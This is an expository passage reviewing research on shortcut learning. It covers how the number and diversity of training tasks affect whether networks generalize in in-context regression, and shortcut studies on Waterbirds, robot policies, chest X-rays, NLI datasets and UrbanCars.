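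In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia text to test whether evidence for hierarchical agreement in one language helps a model learn it in another. They first trained a small language model on one language, with or without sentences that support the hierarchical rule. They then trained it on English with such sentences removed. In the test, the model had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical English sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

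| First language | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The gains from other languages are small, and German evidence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on a second, noisier test. Even with evidence in English, the model was far from reliable agreement after further training on ambiguous text.

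Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained a model on English twice but gave each word a different code the second time, so the two bodies of text shared no vocabulary. The benefit disappeared, even though the grammar was identical. The model had apparently tied what it learned about sentence structure to particular words.

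## In-context learning experiments on the number of training tasks

The grammar experiments varied the sentences within one or two tasks. Researchers have also varied the number of tasks, using problems simple enough that they can calculate the output each competing rule would produce for any prompt.

These experiments study in-context learning, in which a trained network picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For instance, a language model that sees three English words with their French translations can usually translate a fourth. A network could do this by working out the task from the examples or by recognising one of its training tasks. The second method would fail on a task that training didn't include.

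### Recognising a task or estimating it

In the most common version of these experiments, every prompt contains a small linear regression problem. Each input is a list of numbers. To get the output, the researchers multiply each number by a hidden weight, sum the results and add random noise. The weights stay the same throughout a prompt, and each set of weights, or weight vector, is one task. The network reads several inputs with their outputs and predicts the output for one more input. Every training prompt uses one of D tasks that the researchers fixed beforehand.

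The recognition method stores all D vectors. It checks how well each would have predicted the outputs in the prompt and then averages them, giving each vector a share proportional to:

exp(−sum of squared errors ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. After a few examples, one vector usually has nearly the whole share.

Ridge regression stores no tasks and estimates the vector from the prompt alone:

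estimated vector = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, so it fits the noise less closely. If each input is a single number, the estimate is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

Suppose inputs are single numbers, so each task is a slope, and the model was trained only on the slopes 1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.25. A prompt gives the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2, which happen to contain no noise, and the model must predict the output at x = 3.

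| Slope behind the prompt | Correct answer | Recognition | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a training task) | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| 0.5 (a new task) | 1.5 | 3.00 | 1.43 |

With the new slope, the outputs in the prompt are 0.5 and 1. The squared errors add up to 1.25 for a slope of 1 and 11.25 for a slope of −1, so recognition selects 1 and gives twice the correct answer. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 2.5 ÷ 5.25, or about 0.48.

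If the designers want a network that can handle new tasks, ridge regression is the intended rule and recognition is the shortcut. As with the ink marks around skin lesions, the shortcut has the lower training loss, because no method beats recognition on prompts from the D training tasks. Adding more prompts from the same tasks therefore favors the shortcut more strongly. If more tasks are added, the shortcut still works in training, but the network has to store more vectors to use it. The shortcut's advantage also shrinks, because a larger set of training tasks more closely resembles the full range of tasks.

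### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured which method a Transformer learns as D grows. Kirsch and colleagues had also seen in-context learning emerge with more tasks, in a toy classification problem. Raventós and colleagues used linear regression, which let them compare the network with the best possible method for the training tasks and the best possible method for all tasks.

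Each input had eight numbers, and a prompt held up to 16 examples. The researchers drew the weight vectors at random from a normal distribution and trained each network on 128 million prompts, regardless of the number of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the network performed like the recognition method, doing well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it increasingly outperformed the recognition method on new tasks, and with 32,768 it did about as well as ridge regression.

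Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per task while keeping the tasks the same. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra prompts moved the network's answers away from ridge regression. Above a threshold somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, the extra prompts moved the answers towards ridge regression, even though this meant a higher training loss than recognising the training tasks would have given. Adding data without adding tasks can therefore make a network better or worse at new tasks, depending on how many tasks the training data contains.

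To test whether the network was still recognising tasks but had stored them imprecisely, the researchers blurred each stored vector by whatever amount made recognition work best on new tasks. The network still did better than recognition with the blurred vectors.

The threshold also depended on the learner and the problem:

- A smaller network had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making that network deeper or wider raised the threshold, while making the main network wider had no effect.
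- Stronger weight decay, the penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the networks less accurate.
- With 8, 16 and 32 numbers per input, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. It grew about in proportion to the number of inputs, although the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a theoretical result by Lu and colleagues that gives an even lower threshold. In their result, a simplified Transformer with linear attention starts to generalize once there are more training tasks than numbers in each input. For inputs of eight numbers, that would be nine tasks instead of more than 16,000. Linear attention can't express the recognition method, so such a network can't use that shortcut.

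### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which method a network uses from the number of tasks and the length of training. They used three settings:

- In linear regression, the two methods are recognition and ridge regression.
- In "balls and urns", a prompt lists balls drawn from one urn, and the network predicts the next ball. It can recognise one of the D training urns, or it can count colours in the prompt. The best counting rule adds one to each count, so if 4 of 10 balls are red and there are three colours, the chance of red is 5 in 13.
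- In classification, a prompt lists noisy items with their labels and asks for the label of one of those items. The network can remember the label from training or copy it from the prompt.

The researchers treat the network's answer as a mixture of the two methods. Recognition has a share of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−η), which is a half when η is zero and approaches 1 as η increases. They calculate η as:

η = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

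M stands for the memorizing method (recognition) and G for the generalizing one. The left-hand part measures how much training favours recognition because of its lower loss. L_G − L_M is the difference between the two methods' average losses on the training tasks, and N is the number of training steps. Because the exponent 1 − α is below 1, each step adds less than the one before. The constant γ sets the overall rate.

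The right-hand part penalizes recognition for being more complex. The researchers estimate the complexity K of each method by running several file compressors on its code and stored data and keeping the smallest result. The exponent β determines how strongly complexity counts for a particular network. The trade-off is the same as in a two-part code, except that later data counts for less.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs in each analysis. Across 72 configurations of prompt length, task size and network width, the formula closely matched the networks' answers. It explained 97% of the variation in their answers on average for linear regression, and agreed with 92% of their answers for classification. It also matched their answers for combinations of N and D left out of the fit. However, these results cover only prompts from the training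 tasks, and the match was possible partly because each setting had only two plausible methods. The researchers also regard compressed file size as a crude measure of how complex a method is for a Transformer to implement.

### When more training brings recognition back

At the start of training, N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network uses the general method. As N grows, the loss advantage can eventually outweigh the penalty. A network can therefore learn to handle new tasks and then lose that ability with further training on the same tasks. Researchers call this transient generalization, and Singh and colleagues had already observed it in 2023.

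Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which the two methods have equal shares:

N* = (complexity penalty ÷ (γ × loss advantage))^(1 ÷ (1−α))

Adding tasks raises the penalty and lowers the loss advantage. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty and halving the advantage would make N* 16 times as large. The time before the networks switched to recognition also grew faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks returned to recognition more readily, which the formula fits with a smaller β. A larger network may therefore need more tasks to keep using the general method for as long.

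On this account, the apparent threshold may only be the number of tasks at which N* exceeds the length of the experiment. Raventós and colleagues had considered this possibility and trained their smaller networks four times as long. The networks trained on more tasks than the threshold kept moving towards ridge regression. But in the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards recognition even with very many tasks. Under their formula, the general method can still last indefinitely if the two methods' losses become almost equal.

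Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing for the urn setting without fitting anything. With D urns and K colours there are about D × K unknown probabilities. A network can use recognition well only once it has seen more balls than that. The number of prompts needed is therefore around:

D × K ÷ balls per prompt

With 64 colours and 128 balls per prompt, this is about 500 prompts for 1,024 urns and about 4,000 for 8,192. The counting rule is the same for every urn, so the number of prompts needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of urns. With enough urns, a network should therefore learn the counting rule first, and should keep using it for longer the more urns there are. One-layer Transformers matched both predictions. With 32 urns, a network did worse on new urns than if it had guessed every colour with equal probability,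 whereas with 8,192 it followed the counting rule on both old and new urns.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the network inevitably returns to recognition as the data grows, unless something limits its parameters or training. They also object to calling recognition "memorizing", because the network stores the urns and not the individual prompts. The network still generalizes to new prompts from those urns, so an ordinary test would not detect recognition.

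*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) describes the general method in linear regression as an incomplete form of recognising the training tasks. It analyses learners whose internal features stay fixed, so that training changes only how the features combine. With little data, these learners predict from the average training task. With more data they approximate ridge regression, which is the general method, and with more still they pick up the finer statistical details that identify individual training tasks. This gives a simple reason why a network can solve new tasks even though its training objective never rewards it for doing so.

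### A race between circuits and a limit on storage

If recognition always has the lower loss, it is unclear why some networks learn it at once, others only later and others apparently never. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found separate causes by tracing circuits, the parts of a network that carry out specific computations. They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences of ten symbols, where each symbol has its own probabilities for what comes next. A table of these probabilities defines a Markov chain, and each chain is one task. A network can predict the next symbol by identifying the chain and recalling its stored table, or by looking up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the prompt.

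| Number of chains in training | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Recognition, without ever learning the lookup method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The lookup method, then recognition |
| More than about 7,000 | The lookup method, apparently for good |

The lower boundary depends on whether the lookup circuit or the memorizing circuit develops faster. The lookup circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early in training gets more of the training signal, which holds back the other. Near 94 chains, some networks learned the lookup method fairly quickly and others still hadn't learned it after 50,000 steps, even though they differed only in their random seed.

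Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly each circuit trained. When they slowed the training of the lookup circuit without changing what the network could compute, the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, the boundary rose about tenfold. These interventions are better evidence of a race between the circuits than the timing alone, since the chains stayed the same.

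The upper boundary seems to come from limited storage. As the number of chains approached 7,000, the time between learning the lookup method and returning to recognition grew roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ (7,000 − number of chains)². By that formula, the lookup method lasts about 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. A separate estimate of the limit, based on the share of chains that networks had memorized, was about 5,000. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, removing one layer from the part that recalls the stored tables cut the limit by a factor of ten.

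Both estimates are extrapolations. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss was still falling slowly in networks with many chains, so some might eventually have returned to recognition. If the limit is real, it fits Cagnetta and Christensen's conclusion, because limited storage is one of the constraints that would prevent the return. It would also mean that the number of tasks needed for lasting generalization depends on network size, so a number that is enough for a small network may be too few for a larger one.

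### Grokking as a related competition

Grokking is a delayed change from memorizing training examples to following a general rule. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the amount of data determines whether a network ends up using a memorizing circuit or a generalizing one, much as the number of tasks does in these experiments. They call a circuit efficient if it can give the right answer a high score using small weights. Higher scores keep reducing the training loss even after every answer is right, while weight decay penalizes large weights, so the more efficient circuit gradually takes over. Only the memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows, so beyond a critical dataset size, where the two are equally efficient, the generalizing circuit is more efficient. For addition modulo 113, they estimated this size at somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 possible sums.

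Efficiency alone doesn't produce a delay. A simulation showed this using two ready-made answer tables, one right about everything and one right only about the training examples. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation reproduced grokking. When the general table was less efficient, it never took over. When both tables were equally fast to learn, test performance improved from the start.

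The account also predicts that changing the strength of weight decay shouldn't move the critical dataset size, because weight decay penalizes both circuits. When Varma and colleagues made networks lose the general rule by training them further on less data, test accuracy collapsed at nearly the same dataset size for every weight decay strength they tried.

In grokking, the network learns the memorizing circuit first and the general one later, which is the reverse of transient generalization. The training loss explains the difference. In modular addition, both circuits can answer every training example correctly, so the more efficient one eventually prevails. In the regression and urn tasks, recognition has the lower loss, so it can prevail even though it is less efficient. Varma and colleagues suggest that weight decay may still affect which solution prevails, because Singh and colleagues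 found that in-context learning faded without weight decay but remained strong with it.

Later tests suggest a larger role for how quickly networks memorize and generalize. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small Transformers on half of all divisions modulo a prime number. They measured how long each network took to generalize, and how long a network of the same size took to memorize equally many random labels. Small networks generalized without memorizing first, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorize everything. Delayed generalization began at around the network size where memorizing became faster than generalizing, though there was a consistent offset between the predicted and actual sizes.

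The time to memorize depended almost entirely on how much of the network's capacity the labels would fill. Under the researchers' fitted formula, memorizing a dataset takes about 37 passes through the data if it fills a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 if it fills half. A larger prime gives a larger dataset, and the fitted curves implied that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorize first. At 197 and 199, no network size tested memorized first for all ten seeds. More data can therefore favour the general rule by slowing memorization, even before efficiency matters.

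Training on a larger share of the examples also shortens the delay before a network generalizes, when there is one. Across 297 runs that eventually generalized, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the time to generalize was roughly inversely proportional to the square of this share, so doubling the share cut the time to about a quarter. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) used many seeds to measure a threshold in the same share and identified it with Varma and colleagues' critical size.

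### Which tasks the training set covers

The number of training tasks doesn't measure how different they are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained networks on more than seven million regression tasks, a new one in every prompt, but drew them all from a limited region. Each task's weight vector had ten numbers and a length of 1, so the tasks lay on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came only from a cap of the sphere, which contains all the points within a certain angle of a chosen pole. An angle of 180 degrees covers the whole sphere.

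With caps smaller than about 120 degrees, networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. Random noise in the outputs raised this threshold to about 135 degrees. The best possible method for the training tasks would fail at the opposite pole, because it only considers vectors inside the cap. With a cap of 120 degrees, the nearest vector in the cap is 60 degrees from the opposite pole, and using it there would be no more accurate than always answering zero.

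In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, so little of the sphere is left for the model to generalize to. In three dimensions the cap contains only 75%, yet Goddard and colleagues found the switch at about the same angle. The angle between old and new tasks therefore seems to matter more than the share of the space that training covers. Changing the number of layers from two to ten didn't change the angle of the switch either. The angle did vary with the kind of task. It was about 135 degrees for a classification task and either 60 or 135 for a nonlinear one, depending on how the researchers chose the tasks.

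They then trained 480 networks, varying both the angle and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. A few tasks spread over the whole sphere weren't enough even for new tasks close to the pole. Many tasks in a narrow cap were enough only for new tasks inside it. Networks needed both many tasks and a wide spread to do well everywhere. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity instead by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks come from. It also finds that diversity can let networks solve tasks from regions with no training tasks.

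A designer who can choose the training tasks may need very few. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on just four tasks with three weights each. They chose weight vectors that averaged zero and varied equally in every direction, which puts them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and still hadn't memorized the four training tasks after a billion prompts, although in theory it eventually would.

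Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer Transformers on 256 tasks with eight weights each. With random tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and then switched to recognizing the training tasks. They then adjusted the tasks to remove their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are compared with a normal distribution. Networks trained on the adjusted tasks stayed close to ridge regression throughout, and reducing the kurtosis to 30% of its original level delayed the switch. Every set had 256 tasks, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference. Turnbull and Simon argue that adding random tasks helps largely because a bigger sample looks more like the normal distribution it came from.

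These experiments rely on knowing the full range of tasks in advance, which is easy for weight vectors and hard for anything a language model does. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, let alone how to count them. Developers therefore can't use the thresholds from these experiments to determine how many tasks a language model needs. The toy problems do allow a controlled comparison, since researchers can change only the tasks and check the network's answers against each method's exact predictions.

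The new tasks in these tests also differ from the old ones in limited ways. Goddard and colleagues cite other work in which Transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed form, or when the new weight vectors were at right angles to all the training ones. In the last case, a shortcut can persist no matter how many training tasks there are. For example, if the eighth weight were zero in every training task, the network would have no reason to use the eighth input and could ignore it even in a new task where the output depended only on that input.

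## Shortcut studies in images, text and robotics

Because nobody can list every rule that would fit a set of photographs, sentences or robot recordings, researchers usually pick one suspected shortcut, find or make examples where it gives the wrong answer, and measure accuracy on those examples separately.

### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a widely used dataset of this kind, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background is a shortcut. About 240 of the 4,795 training images don't fit this pattern, including 56 of waterbirds on land.

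The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. A network that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on its worst group. After ordinary training, a network pretrained on other photographs scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

The same network classified the training images almost perfectly in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it often misclassified new images of waterbirds on land. This resembles the toy network that classifies by colour and memorizes the exceptions.

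Sagawa and colleagues then used group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which trains networks to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 76.9%. Adding a penalty on large weights, strong enough to prevent memorizing, raised it to 84.6%. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorize the exceptions. The images were the same throughout, so a small set of distinguishing examples can have very different effects depending on how much training emphasizes them.

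Changing the images works better. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gave the training birds random backgrounds, which made the background useless for predicting the label. Worst-group accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary training and 86.3% for group DRO in the same experiments. When an image-generating model made the edits, worst-group accuracy was only 80.0%. Across the datasets Alavi tested, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type, so most of them left the shortcut intact.

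The remedy also depends on what the network has already learned. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, Alavi retrained only the final layer of a pretrained network on edited images and reached 95.7%. Retraining the whole network gave 98.2%. For a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, retraining the final layer gave 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. The pretrained network could apparently already recognise birds without relying on the background, but the other network had never learned to recognise cats and dogs well.

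### Robot recordings from separate laboratories

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of more than a million robot recordings from smaller datasets that different teams collected independently. Developers use it to train general-purpose robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In a simulator, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, instructed three such policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently reached for a can of Coke instead. The spoon task came from one of the smaller datasets and the Coke task from another, which suggests that the policies chose a task based on how the scene looked and ignored the instruction.

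Xing and colleagues measured how much the images and instructions varied within 27 of these datasets. Every dataset, even one designed to be diverse, varied far less than common collections of photographs. The datasets also had little in common, which the researchers call fragmentation. Only 165 of about 182,000 tasks appeared in more than one dataset.

They explain the resulting shortcuts by the dependence between factors that matter for the task, such as the instruction, and factors that don't, such as the camera position. They measure it as:

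dependence = 2 × I ÷ (H(camera) + H(instruction))

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to state the camera position or the instruction. I is the mutual information, the number of bits saved in stating one when the other is known. Dependence is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose lab A always films from the left and asks only for a spoon, while lab B always films from the right and asks only for a can. Camera side and requested object don't vary within either dataset, so they are correlated only when the datasets are merged. The table counts recordings.

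| Training data | Left camera, spoon | Right camera, can | Left camera, cup | Right camera, cup | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Lab B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Both labs | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both labs, with a cup filmed in each | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.52 |

For two datasets of equal size that share no camera positions or instructions, Xing and colleagues prove that:

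dependence = 4 ÷ (C + 4)

C is the sum of four entropies, those of the camera and the instruction within each dataset. The proof assumes that camera and instruction are unrelated within each dataset. If each lab combined four camera positions with four instructions, C would be 8 and the dependence would fall to a third. Sharing positions or instructions between the labs lowers the upper limit on the dependence, and complete overlap brings that limit to zero.

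This measure can fall even when the shortcut still works perfectly. If each lab used four camera positions but kept its single instruction, the dependence would drop to a half, yet the camera position would still determine the instruction. The extra positions might lengthen the shortcut, as the 200 scattered colours did in the toy warehouse, but they wouldn't make it fail. It would fail if the same camera position came with several instructions, because the position would no longer determine which task to perform.

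Xing and colleagues tested their account in a simulator where a robot arm moves a bowl onto a plate from one of ten starting positions. One training dataset paired certain starting positions with one range of camera angles, and a second dataset paired other positions with another range. At test time, the researchers swapped the pairings. Three kinds of policy relied less on the camera angle when the researchers widened the range of angles within each dataset or brought the two ranges closer together. Adding starting positions helped the two policies that received written instructions but not the one that received only images.

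The policies tended to stop using the shortcut before they could do the task properly, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that a policy still relies on it. Because the researchers chose camera angles near the point where each policy's behaviour changed, the results show the direction of the effect but not how much variety a real dataset needs. Widening two ranges around fixed centres also brings their edges closer together, so that part of the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety within the datasets from the effect of the gap between them.

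In one case, more variety made one policy perform worse. The researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each task its own angle, and the policy's success on the swapped test fell to zero. Several tasks had shared each of the original two angles, so the policy had needed some other cue to tell them apart, but now the angle alone identified the task.

A test on a real robot arm gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained policy π0 on two objects, each filmed by a different camera. It succeeded in 20% of swapped tests and scored 0.6 for shortcut reliance, where 0 means none. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75% and cut the score to 0. The policy stopped relying on the camera even though the camera still predicted which of the original two objects the instruction named, as in the last row of the table.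 Each camera now appeared with two different instructions, so the policy couldn't succeed using the camera alone.

Where new recordings are too expensive, developers can alter old ones. Xing and colleagues used an image-generating model to show each recording from the other camera's position, which raised success to 55% and cut the shortcut score to 0.15. They also reduced reliance on shortcuts by digitally swapping objects between scenes. They haven't tried either method on the full collection, and they don't know which shortcuts a policy uses when it is trained on all of it. Later studies have built on their account and proposed other remedies, some of which need no further training.

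### X-rays from a second hospital

Pooling data from different hospitals can cause the same problem. *When More is Less* compares networks trained on chest X-rays from one hospital with networks trained on X-rays from two, in 108 comparisons across four hospitals and nine diagnostic labels. The networks were tested on patients from both hospitals, grouped by hospital and by whether they had the condition. Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered accuracy on the worst group in 47 comparisons (43%), even though the tests included that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of images fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

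Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia. A network needed only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an image to tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. In 37 of the 47 cases where performance fell, accuracy rose for patients who fit the shortcut and fell for the others.

Adding training data from a second hospital nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. The researchers suggest that networks rely more on which hospital an image came from when the disease is harder to see. Pneumonia was harder to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%, compared with 36% for an enlarged heart.

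To remove the correlation, the researchers discarded images of patients without the condition until it was equally common at both hospitals. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, though only 33 of those then did better than training on one hospital. Balancing did harm in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data. Adding a hospital had increased the variety of scanners and patients but left the hospital correlated with the diagnosis, and balancing removed that correlation along with some of the variety. The experiments used one type of network and never combined more than two hospitals, but the same mechanism later appeared in the robot experiments, a very different setting.

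### When an unbalanced dataset helps

Balancing the training data makes a shortcut useless but doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (July 2026), Chou and Hoang reported a case in which small Transformers learned the intended rule more often when the shortcut usually worked.

Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network was trained to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to use only whether the largest number was odd or even. For 3, 8, 15, 2 and 7, the sum is 35 and the largest number is 15, so both rules give "odd". Changing the 7 to a 6 makes the sum even, but the shortcut still gives "odd". The researchers varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut was right and trained 30 networks with different random seeds for each setting. The table shows how many networks at some point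 classified every example correctly in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong.

| Training examples that fit the shortcut | Two layers, two attention heads | One layer, one attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| 70% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| 90% | 23 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Chou and Hoang attribute the benefit to shortcut saturation, in which a network learns the shortcut so well that the 10% of examples contradicting it drive most further learning. In the larger networks, those examples had about 17 times as much influence on the weights as the rest by the end of training. The ratio was about 9 in the smallest networks, but none of them learned the intended rule with this mixture, so saturation can't be enough by itself. The researchers suggest that a second layer gives the network room to build the intended rule alongside the shortcut.

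The same results may also be explained by the shortcut teaching the networks part of the intended rule. A network has to learn which numbers are odd both to use the shortcut and to work out whether the sum is odd. When the shortcut was at its strongest, the larger networks already separated odd from even numbers well, scoring 0.80 on a measure with a maximum of 0.87, compared with 0.29 with balanced data. The shortcut and the rule shared this kind of arithmetic in all four of the researchers' main tasks, so the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

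The effect has other conditions:

- What mattered was how far the shortcut was from chance, in either direction. In a task with three possible answers, where the shortcut was the first number's remainder after division by 3, the larger networks succeeded in 93% of runs when it was right 15% of the time, in 90% when it was right half the time, and in none when it was right a third of the time.
- A second layer didn't always help. With three answers and the largest number as the shortcut, the best one-layer setting succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer setting in 27%.
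- In an easier version, with numbers from 0 to 10, the larger networks succeeded in all ten runs even with balanced data.
- Success could be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 networks reached a perfect score with the 90% mixture, but 15 of them later fell back to the shortcut.

Alavi's results from November 2026 suggest that this is an exception. Like balancing, random edits break the link between a shortcut and the label, but they raised worst-group accuracy on photographs to well over 90%. Alavi's networks could learn the intended rule once the shortcut no longer predicted the label, while Chou and Hoang's larger networks almost never learned it from balanced data in the original task. Before balancing a dataset, a developer would want to know which of these results to expect.

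### Adding and editing sentences

Language datasets also contain shortcuts. In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote contradictions for MultiNLI, a large training set, often used words such as "never" and "nobody". Sagawa and colleagues grouped sentence pairs by the correct answer and by whether the second sentence contained such a word. They found that a network trained on MultiNLI scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group.

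*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for three shortcuts based on shared words. In each row, a model using the shortcut would wrongly judge that the second sentence follows from the first.

| The shortcut accepts a second sentence that is | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Made only of words from the first | The judge thanked the baker. | The baker thanked the judge. |
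| An unbroken string of words from the first | The judge near the baker slept. | The baker slept. |
| A complete phrase or clause of the first | If the judge slept, the baker left. | The judge slept. |

In half the pairs in HANS, the second sentence follows from the first, so a network that used these shortcuts would score 50%. Networks that did well on ordinary tests got most of the other half wrong, although results differ a lot between random seeds. Pairs that contradict the shortcuts are rare in MultiNLI.

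In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) made new training pairs by swapping the subject and object of existing sentences. This kept the same words but changed their order, which the shortcut ignores. The new pairs added well under 1% to the dataset, yet accuracy on HANS pairs that test word order rose from 28% to 73%, with no loss on the ordinary test. Accuracy also improved on some constructions that the new pairs didn't contain. The researchers concluded that the pretrained network could already represent sentence structure, but that the original training data did little to make it use this ability for the task.

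Less targeted changes have since given smaller gains. Alavi trained a network on 12 families of automatic rewrites and raised its HANS score from 59.0% to 64.7%. Methods for selecting the most useful families did no better than using all 12. The two studies used different parts of the test, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

People apply the same idea to whole datasets by creating minimally edited examples. They change as few words as needed to change the correct answer, for example by turning "a gripping film" into "a tedious film" in a review. The unchanged words appear in both the original and the edited version, which have different labels, so those words can't predict the label within the pair.

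This method has had mixed results. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the edited words are good evidence for the label, but that a network trained on them may not learn other good evidence that nobody edited. For example, if editors always changed the adjective, a network could learn to look at adjectives and ignore a sentence such as "I left after ten minutes". The edits can also strengthen shortcuts already in the data. Joshi and He conclude that the edits were too similar. Thousands of edited pairs may therefore add little if people make the same few kinds of change. Min and colleagues needed only a few pairs because theirs contradicted one known shortcut.

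Faulty edits are another risk. Alavi deliberately included some edited Waterbirds images in which the bird had been swapped for the other kind but the label had stayed the same. When the training edits randomized the background but not the watermark, making 5% of them faulty cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Randomizing both made the network more tolerant of faulty edits. Checking a sample of the edits by hand could therefore help more than generating more of them.

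### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

Real images usually contain several shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that suppressing one often makes a network rely more on another. Their UrbanCars dataset contains images of cars labelled urban, such as sedans, or country, such as trucks. In the training set, the background matches the car's label in 95% of images, and so does a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both fail to match in only 0.25% of images.

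The researchers applied group DRO with labels for one shortcut, the other, or both. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost when each cue pointed to the wrong type of car.

| Shortcuts labelled for training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
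| Background and object | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labelling only one shortcut made the network rely more on the other. General-purpose changes to the training images had similar side effects. One common method, pasting part of one image over another, roughly tripled the loss from a wrong background.

Li and colleagues found a related problem in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network often classified the images as cartons. Repainting the training images in other styles is meant to reduce reliance on texture, but it increased reliance on the watermark because the watermark stayed visible.

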